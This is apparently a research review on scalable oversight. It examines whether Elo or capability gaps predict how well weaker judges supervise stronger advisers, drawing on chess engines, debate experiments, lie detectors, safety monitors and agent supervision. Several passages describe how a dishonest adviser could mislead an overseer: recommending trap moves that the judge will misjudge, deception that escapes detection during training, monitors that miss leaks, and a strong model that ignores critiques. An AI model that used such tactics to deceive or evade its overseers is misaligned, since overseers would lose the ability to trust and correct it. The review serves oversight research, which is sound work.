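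In another comparison, a model chose which answer to defend. When it was the only adviser, judges were usually right when it was right and usually wrong when it was wrong. When a second model argued against it, judges did somewhat worse in the cases where the first model was right and much better in those where it was wrong. Averaging over both kinds of case would hide most of this effect.

### Later experiments

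Most studies since 2025 have examined when a stronger model's arguments help a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, a second copy acted as critic and agreed or disagreed, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer argued for its solution without a critic. The last column gives the change in the judge's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

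| Problems | Stronger model (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Gain from a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 |

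The gap in problem-solving doesn't explain the results for code. Two pairs had almost the same gap, about 9 percentage points, and only one of them benefited. The pair with the largest gap on code didn't benefit either. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points, which is still clearly above zero.)

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that did distinguish the three pairs that benefited from the two that didn't. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Each pair met both conditions or neither, so the study can't show which one matters more. Because they tested only five pairs, they treat the link between these conditions and the benefit as a hypothesis. If it holds up, the horizontal axis for this kind of oversight should be the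 difference in how accurately the critic and the judge assess solutions, which an experimenter can measure before running any debates.

The best protocol may also change with the gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* kept two advisers fixed and varied the judge. It compared debate with a format in which the advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The collaborative format was 6.3% better than debate for the weakest judge, and 3.7% and 2.8% worse for two stronger ones. The researchers left out a second pair of advisers because the judges tested with it hardly differed in ability, which shows how hard it is to find overseers with a wide range of ability among existing models.

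It is less clear how long the exchange should be. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Elasky and colleagues found no measurable loss when they removed the rebuttals. Unlike in those studies, the debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) were learning from the judge's decisions. With a deliberately weakened judge, a critique helped, and a reply to the critique helped further. The weakened judge with the reply led to nearly the same final accuracy as the normal judge without it. The judge became less reliable during training, and the speed of this decline seemed to matter more than the judge's initial reliability. Curves measured with fixed models, like those of Engels and colleagues, can't show this decline.

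*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study from the research group FAR.AI, found that oversight improved as the supervised model grew. In the study, a lie detector screens a model's answers during training. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected deception fell from 34% for a Llama model with one billion parameters to 14% for one with 405 billion. Qwen models showed a similar but noisier trend. Each comparison holds the detector's hit rate fixed across model sizes, so the result doesn't show whether a good detector would be harder to build for larger models.

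#### People and models as judges

Engels and colleagues used only language models as judges when measuring their curves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about applying such curves to people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. Human judges were correct 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after (p = 0.028). The judges didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer.

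The human judges started below 50% because the researchers arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken belief about the topic. Of 92 judgments, 38 were correct at first and 53 (57.6%) were correct after the debates. The debates corrected mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% isn't clearly better than chance at that sample size, so the result doesn't show that people became reliable judges.

The model judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance (p = 0.068). Carro and colleagues could only roughly estimate the size of each capability gap. They used benchmark leaderboards to establish that the debater was stronger, and judged the gap to be largest for people and small open models and smallest for the leading commercial models. People and small open models responded to debate differently, despite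 being grouped together.

### Language models and engines compared

With language models, experimenters can study the tasks people care about, such as checking code or weighing an argument. The advisor can explain its advice, invent a plausible objection or appeal to the overseer's existing beliefs. A chess engine can offer only a move, a score and a line of play, so an experiment with engines cannot test persuasion in words.

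Engines are much better than language models for setting the capability gap. The fourteen language models covered 274 Arena points, while node limits on a single version of Stockfish can cover more than 1,000 Elo points. The engine's rating also comes from the same game in which the overseer judges advice, whereas an Arena rating comes from a different activity. A 400-point Arena gap means voters would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven, which has no fixed relationship to a 400-point gap in chess.

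*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* raises two further problems with using weak language models as overseers. They may follow arguments so poorly that their judgements are mostly noise, and the gap between them and a stronger model may not resemble the gap between a person and a superhuman system. The second problem also applies to a weakened chess engine, arguably more strongly.

Some experimenters adjust the gap between language models by controlling what the judge knows. The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* comb

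ines debaters and a judge of different sizes with an adjustable knowledge gap, based on page-length descriptions of fictional subjects. This allows finer steps than swapping models, but it varies information and does not change reasoning ability.

Experimenters could also give game engines separate ratings for separate roles. They could have every engine setting judge advice from every other setting, with the advisor sometimes arguing for a bad move, and fit one rating for judging and one for misleading. Plotting both ratings against playing strength would show whether an extra 100 points of playing strength helps the overseer as much as it helps the advisor.

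## Whether an Elo gap is the gap that matters for supervision

Elo is a reasonable choice for the horizontal axis of an oversight curve. Ratings are calculated from wins, draws and losses, so nobody has to decide in advance what makes a player good. One scale can hold a beginner, a grandmaster and Stockfish, even if the link between human and engine ratings is loose. Elo also usually ranks players in the right order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, analysed 4.7 million Lichess games between strong players. When they kept only pairs who had met more than 80 times, the main pattern in the results was fully transitive, meaning that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

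Elo also matches a measure that doesn't use game results. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) scored players' moves with an engine and found that move quality rose smoothly with Elo. Players with the same rating in the late 1970s, early 1990s and late 2000s made moves of nearly the same quality, so the scale had hardly drifted in thirty years.

But a measure can rank players correctly and still be a poor guide to how hard one of them is to supervise.

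### One move and a whole game

An Elo gap describes whole games, while an overseer often judges a single move. The forum user who proposed the experiment with two unlabelled engines worked out how much this could matter. Suppose each player makes 30 moves, and each move shifts the balance by a small, partly random amount that is independent of the others and follows the same distribution. The stronger player's average lead over the whole game is then 30 times its average lead on one move, but the random variation is only √30, or about 5.5, times as large. Relative to the random variation, the lead on one move is therefore about 5.5 times smaller than the lead over the game.

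An Elo gap of 300 points gives the stronger engine an expected score of 85% over a game. On a single move, the gap shrinks to 300/5.5, or about 55 points, which gives an expected score of 58%. An overseer who could measure each move's contribution perfectly would still need about 76 moves from each engine to identify the better one with 95% confidence. Even a gap of 2,700 points, roughly the difference between a novice and a top engine, would shrink to about 490 points on a single move, for an expected score of 94%.

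The size of an Elo gap depends on the length of the contest. If chess players met only in nine-game matches and each match counted as one result, every gap would roughly triple, even though no player had improved. A 400-point gap in chess may therefore reflect a quite different advantage per move from a 400-point gap in Go.

The rival view is that most moves hardly matter and a few blunders decide the game. Suppose the first serious blunder always loses, and play goes on until someone makes one. If the weaker player blunders on a share a of moves and the stronger on a share b, the stronger player wins about a/(a + b) of the games, which makes the gap

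D = 400 × log10(a / b).

A gap of 300 points then means that the weaker player blunders 5.6 times as often, for instance on 5% of moves against 0.9%. The University at Buffalo lecture notes *CSE702 Spring 2025 Week 5* (2025) use the same 5% for a weak player, who will probably lose a 30-move game by blundering. The chance of at least one blunder in those 30 moves is 79%. If an overseer compared one random move from each player, neither move would be a blunder in 94% of cases. When exactly one was a blunder, the weaker player would have made it 85% of the time, so that one comparison would be as informative as a whole game.

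Keren's experiment supports the blunder view for weak players, since one strong move helped a lot at the right moment and not at all at a random one. This view also makes the objection easier to answer, because an experimenter can avoid most of the dilution by selecting positions where the choice of move matters. But the horizontal axis then describes whole games while the vertical axis describes selected positions, so the slope of the curve depends partly on how the experimenter selected them.

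### Skill modelled one move at a time

Regan and Haworth's method gives a more direct view of what a rating means for a single move. They had the engine Rybka 3 evaluate up to 50 legal moves in each position, to a depth of 13. For each move i, they calculated δᵢ, the distance in pawns between that move and the best one, scaled down when one side is already ahead. Their model of a player has two numbers. The sensitivity s measures how small a difference the player can notice, and lower is better. The consistency c measures how reliably the player avoids large mistakes, and higher is better. If p₀ is the probability of choosing the best move, the probability of choosing move i is

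pᵢ = p₀ ^ exp((δᵢ / s)^c),

and p₀ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to 1. A move equal to the best has an exponent of 1 and so the same probability. The exponent grows as the move gets worse, and its probability falls.

They fitted s and c to games between players within about 10 to 20 points of each round rating. These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009, with the average error in scaled pawns:

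| Elo | s | c | Chose the engine's first move | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.080 | 0.513 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 0.100 | 0.492 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2100 | 0.130 | 0.471 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1800 | 0.149 | 0.450 | 45.4% | 0.122 |
| 1600 | 0.168 | 0.436 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

In a level position with only two legal moves, one of them half a pawn worse, the scaling turns that half pawn into ln(1.5), or 0.41. For a player rated 2700, (0.41/0.080)^0.513 is about 2.3, so the exponent is e^2.3, or about 10. Solving p₀ + p₀^10 = 1 gives p₀, the probability of choosing the better move, as 83%. For a player rated 1600, the exponent is about 4.3 and p₀ is 74%. With a gap of 1,100 points, the Elo formula gives the weaker player about one point in 560 games against the stronger one, but their probabilities of choosing the better move here differ by only 9 percentage points.

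The table also shows that an overseer learns little by counting good moves. Players rated 2700 found the engine's first choice 4.5 percentage points more often than players rated 2400. Someone who knew the engine's choices and only counted how often each player matched them would need about 260 moves from each to identify the stronger player with 85% confidence. The result of a single game gives about the same confidence because it also reflects how bad the mistakes were.

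The model treats successive moves as independent, although players follow plans. Regan and Haworth also rate Rybka at this depth at about 2650 to 2700, no stronger than the best players whose moves it was used to evaluate. The figures for those players may therefore partly measure agreement with Rybka. Riis made the same complaint about Crafty.

A player's rating is an average over very different positions. The University at Buffalo notes describe a demonstration with players rated below 2000. Their moves matched a rating below 1100 in positions where they had thought for at least 300 seconds, and more than 2800 where they had taken at most 8 seconds. People think longest when they are in trouble and hardly at all about obvious recaptures, so the difference comes mainly from the positions. An overseer rated 1900 is in effect much weaker than that on hard decisions, which most need oversight.

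### The same gap at different heights

The forum proposer asked whether it is easier to tell an 1800 engine from a 2100 or a 2700 from a 3300. That question is still open, but the blunder model gives some idea of what to expect. If both players' blunder rates fall by a factor of 100, the ratio between them stays the same and so does the Elo gap, but a weaker player who blundered once in 20 moves now blunders once in 2,000. An overseer waiting for a revealing mistake has to watch a hundred times as many moves, and the mistake is probably harder to recognise.

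In real games between top engines, blunders are rare and draws compress the ratings, so two engines 300 points apart must differ by more than the simple ratio suggests. Gaining 300 points takes Stockfish 16.1 about one doubling of the node count at 512 nodes per move, but it took Houdini 3 more than three doublings above half a million nodes. The stronger engine's advantage could be easier for an overseer to see when it comes from eight times the search rather than twice.

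Among people, equal Elo gaps correspond to roughly similar differences in move quality. In Regan and Haworth's figures, average error falls by 16% from 1800 to 2100, 27% from 2100 to 2400, and 24% from 2400 to 2700. This unevenness is not a major concern, but the figures stop at 2700, and the most interesting advisors are rated far above that.

A defender of Elo can accept this objection and use the overseer's and advisor's ratings as two separate numbers, which Engels and colleagues' oversight games also required. The objection applies only to plotting the difference between the ratings without the ratings themselves.

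### Gaps that don't add up

A single scale works only if the gaps between players add up. Bertrand and colleagues show that they may not, even when the players have a clear order. Suppose A scores 55% against both B and C, while B scores 95% against C. The order from strongest to weakest is A, B, C. But if each pair plays equally often, B averages 1.40 points per round to A's 1.10, and a fitted Elo scale puts B about 77 points above A. The scale predicts that B will score 61% against A, but B actually scores 45%.

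The error can grow when the pool contains many similar players, a problem that *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes as manipulation by clones. In the same example, adding more copies of C pushes B's lead over A towards 477 points, because the ratings then depend almost entirely on results against C. A ladder of node limits consists almost entirely of near-copies, so an unrelated engine added to it could get a badly wrong rating.

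Something like this has already happened with engines, since no single set of ratings fitted the results of Flick and colleagues' three Stockfish settings. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player two numbers, a strength u and a consistency v. A's chance of beating B then depends on

v_A × v_B × (u_A − u_B).

For a given gap in strength, a player with high consistency beats weaker opponents more reliably and loses to stronger ones more reliably. Averaged over a wide range of games, accounting for consistency predicted unseen match-ups better than Elo did.

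Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are a more serious failure, since no ranking can describe them. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that cycles are common among mid-level players and rare among the very best and the very worst. A plot with skill on the vertical axis and the amount of cycling on the horizontal axis therefore resembles a spinning top, a shape they found in nine games. They also proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, because players can pass each other about 1,000 bits through their moves before the result is settled. Programs could use those bits to recognise each other and then win or lose according to any table of results agreed in advance. Nobody plays like that, so the proof is little evidence of how often ordinary players form cycles.

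*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) analysed more than a billion records of human games. Cycles, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, were most common at ratings between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are, and became rarer at higher ratings. A typical human overseer is therefore in the range where style matters most, and their rating may be a poor guide to how they do against a particular opponent.

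Elo can also fail completely to predict results against a player built to exploit one opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs that lose to amateurs but beat a superhuman Go engine in over 97% of games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences, and none withstood newly trained attackers.

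Non-additive Elo gaps between ordinary engines at different node limits are easy to detect with a few matches between engines more than one level apart. If an advisor has learned from one overseer's mistakes, oversight could fail almost every time even though the advisor has a lower Elo rating than the overseer.

### Checking, finding and persuading

Checking a move can require less skill than finding it. To show that a move loses, an overseer needs only one good reply to each move the advisor could try next. According to the University at Buffalo notes, most human mistakes are also shallow, meaning that an engine can refute them at low depth. An overseer several hundred points weaker than the advisor may therefore catch many of the advisor's errors, in which case the Elo gap overstates the difficulty of supervision.

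This advantage probably shrinks as the advisor improves. According to the same notes, the higher a player's rating, the deeper an engine must search to recognize the player's major mistakes, and this relationship is strong enough that one could estimate the rating from the mistakes alone. "Low depth" for an engine may also be well beyond what a person can calculate.

Confirming that a good move is good can be much harder than refuting a bad one, since the overseer has to consider every reasonable reply. A sound sacrifice looks like a blunder until the search goes deep enough. A weak overseer may therefore be fairly good at rejecting bad advice but poor at accepting surprising good advice. A single number for the gap can't describe both abilities, which is another reason to score them separately.

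The lecture notes also suggest that weaker players go wrong largely because "shiny objects" divert them. When the model accounts for how moves look at lower search depths, it gives an inferior move the highest probability in 10% to 20% of positions. In these positions, a player of that level will probably fall into a small trap. A dishonest advisor would do best to recommend such moves, and to find them it must predict the overseer. An engine can play strong chess without predicting its opponent, because it looks for moves that work against the best reply.

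Playing strength is a poor measure of how well an advisor explains its moves. Of two advisors with the same rating, one may give short, forcing lines of play and the other long, obscure ones. An overseer who can look four half-moves ahead benefits only from the short, forcing lines. An experimenter can reduce the problem by fixing the format of the advice, for instance to one move and six half-moves of play.

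### Three studies from 2026

A more radical objection is that oversight may depend less on capability than on what the overseer knows to look for and when it acts. Three studies from 2026 offer some support for this, though each has a feature that limits what it implies about the gap.

Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, tested nine language models as safety monitors. Each read a short exchange in which an assistant gave a user a piece of personal data, and had to decide whether the data belonged to that user or had leaked from someone else's account. Xu could control how visible the leaks were. If TV is the total variation distance between clean and leaking transcripts, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable), then no monitor can exceed

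balanced accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

When TV was 0, all nine models scored at chance, which was the best possible result. When it was 1, the leaks were obvious, such as a delivery address given as "O+", a blood type, and a 20-line program caught all of them. The models averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, so individual models fell 30 to 49 points short of a perfect score.

The shortfall was not detectably related to the models' general capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71), although a sample of nine models can reveal only a large effect. Telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field helped far more. Across the seven models tested with and without this instruction, it raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the shortfall.

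The models were fairly old, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones might make the check unprompted. Xu also varied only the monitor, with no stronger system trying to get anything past it, so the study tested the overseer's capability but not the effect of a capability gap. The study still identifies a kind of failure that chess engines can't reproduce. An engine used as overseer doesn't have to be told what to check, because searching for a refutation is built into it.

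In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weak model only had to suggest how to improve an answer rather than judge it, and the strong model then revised its own work. On 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the weak model got 40% right alone and the strong one 71.67%. After reading the weak model's critiques, the strong model got 75%.

That is a rise from 43 to 45 problems, which could easily be chance. The gain was larger on a test of following detailed instructions, where a different strong model's score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. When a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, the strong model solved 77.8% without critiques and 90.8% with them. When the researchers reused the critique that looked most harmful, the model still solved 88.0%. A control in which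 the strong model revises its work without a critique would show how much the critic contributes.

On difficult science questions, the worst critiques removed the entire benefit at 16 attempts (83.3%, against 83.8% without critiques), so the quality of a critique matters there. But this kind of supervision depends on a cooperative advisor, because a dishonest strong model could ignore the suggestion.

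In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), models supervised agents doing simulated office work for an online retailer. The supervisor followed a recorded run and could replace one action, just before an irreversible step such as a refund. The researchers restored the simulation to that point and let the agent continue five times. The supervisor's score was how much it raised the agent's success rate compared with replaying the original action, minus 5 points for each intervention. Of the 87 runs, 62 had been heading for failure.

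| Supervisor | Net score | Output tokens per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | 5,906 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | 1,008 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model with public weights, was statistically tied with the leader. GPT-6.1 Sol came last, though it was among the better models at diagnosing the same failures afterwards. Its corrections raised the agents' success by 45.2 points when it was shown a full run and told that it had failed, but by only 30.6 points when it had to intervene live (p = 0.002). It tended to intervene early by making the agent read something, after which the agent could still repeat its mistake.

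These results separate the ability to explain a failure from the ability to prevent one, which an Elo rating or any other general score would combine. They are weaker evidence about how a capability gap affects supervision. The supervised agents were small models, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, so as a supervisor it was mostly overseeing copies of itself. The makers' flagship models did not take part as live supervisors. The two leading supervisors also wrote several times as much per decision as the others, so thinking time may explain part of their lead.

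None of the three studies kept the overseer fixed while making the supervised system stronger, so none shows that the gap is unimportant. They do suggest that a general capability score can miss large differences in how well an overseer does a particular job. Elasky and colleagues' results for debate are consistent with this, since the difference between the critic and the judge in how well they assess solutions predicted the benefit better than the difference in how well they solve problems.

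### Other ways to measure the gap

One alternative is to measure *expected score lost* on a fixed list of positions. The overseer and the advisor each choose a move in every position without help. A reference engine estimates the expected score after each chosen move and after the best move, and the difference is the loss. The gap is the overseer's average loss minus the advisor's.

This measure is calculated for each move, so longer games don't inflate it, and it comes from the same kind of position as the oversight task. The experimenter can calculate it separately for quiet and tactical positions, or for easy and hard ones. Expected score is also a better unit than pawns, since losing half a pawn matters in a level position but hardly at all when a player is a queen ahead. But the conversion from an engine's evaluation to an expected score depends on the players' strength, as explained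 in the University at Buffalo notes, so the experimenter must use the same conversion for everyone. The reference engine must also be much stronger than the advisor, or players will score better for resembling it.

The experimenter can also measure the gap in *discrimination*, the ability to tell good advice from bad. The experimenter prepares pairs of moves, one good and one bad, and records how often the overseer and the advisor each pick the good one unaided. The gap is the difference between the two rates. It should predict oversight success better than the gap in playing strength does, because discrimination is closer to the overseer's job. But if the experimenter measures discrimination on the same positions and in the same format as the oversight test, the result is circular, because both tests measure the same skill in the same way. The pairs should therefore come from separate positions,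 and the overseer shouldn't see the advisor's lines. The experimenter can then measure how much the protocol adds to what the overseer could already tell.

Time odds are most useful where supervisors have more time than the system they supervise. A person may spend an hour checking something an AI system produced in a minute. If an overseer has 100 times the advisor's thinking time and needs 64 times as much to play equally well, the gap may not matter in practice. If it needs 10,000 times as much, the extra time alone won't close the gap.

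Which of two gaps is larger can depend on which of these measures is used. An overseer with an excellent evaluation but little search may lose little expected score in quiet positions and a lot in tactical ones, while an overseer that chooses partly at random loses some in both. The two could have the same Elo rating and the same average loss but quite different discrimination.

### Equal Elo, different handicaps

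The most direct way to test whether the Elo gap is what makes supervision hard is to hold it constant and change everything else. If it is, overseers weakened to the same rating by different methods should do equally well against the same advisor.

The experimenter could build four overseers:

- an engine with its full network and a low node limit;
- an engine with a poor network and a higher node limit;
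- an engine with a generous node limit and random noise added to the scores it uses for both playing and judging;
- a Maia network set to imitate people, which needs a fixed rule for judging, such as preferring the move to which it gives the higher probability.

The next step is to adjust the four overseers until each scores close to 50% against every other. Because Elo gaps don't always add, the overseers should also score about the same against two or three outside opponents, including one near the advisor's strength. The advisor should be an unrelated engine, so that no overseer shares its network or playing tendencies. All four overseers then judge the same good and bad advice in the same positions.

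With 1,000 games per pair, errors in the ratings would hardly matter. Detecting a 5-percentage-point difference in accuracy between two overseers takes roughly 1,500 judgements from each, or somewhat fewer if they judge the same positions. At the slope in the earlier worked example, a 5-point difference would mean the choice of handicap affected accuracy as much as a difference of 200 Elo points, so a curve measured with one handicap would poorly predict accuracy with another.

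Large differences seem likely, at least under some protocols. Seeing the advisor's line of play should help the node-limited overseer more than the one with the poor network, and repeated votes should help the noisy one most. Without either aid, the four overseers might differ much less. The experimenter should therefore run the test under at least two protocols before concluding that Elo is adequate.

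The same test works for advisors, by comparing a noisy advisor with a node-limited one of the same rating. The noisy advisor will sometimes recommend a move that loses a piece at once, which even a weak overseer can refute, while the node-limited advisor errs mainly where the refutation is many moves deep. If overseers catch far more of the noisy advisor's mistakes, then the Elo gap alone is a poor guide to how hard an advisor is to supervise, and one also needs to know what kinds of mistakes it makes.

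If Elo fails, the same data can help the experimenter choose a replacement. The experimenter sets each handicap at several strengths to get one oversight curve per handicap, then plots all the curves against each candidate measure in turn. The curves should coincide when plotted against the right measure. If no measure does this, the experimenter should publish a separate curve for each handicap and predict results for human overseers only from the handicap that produces mistakes most like theirs.
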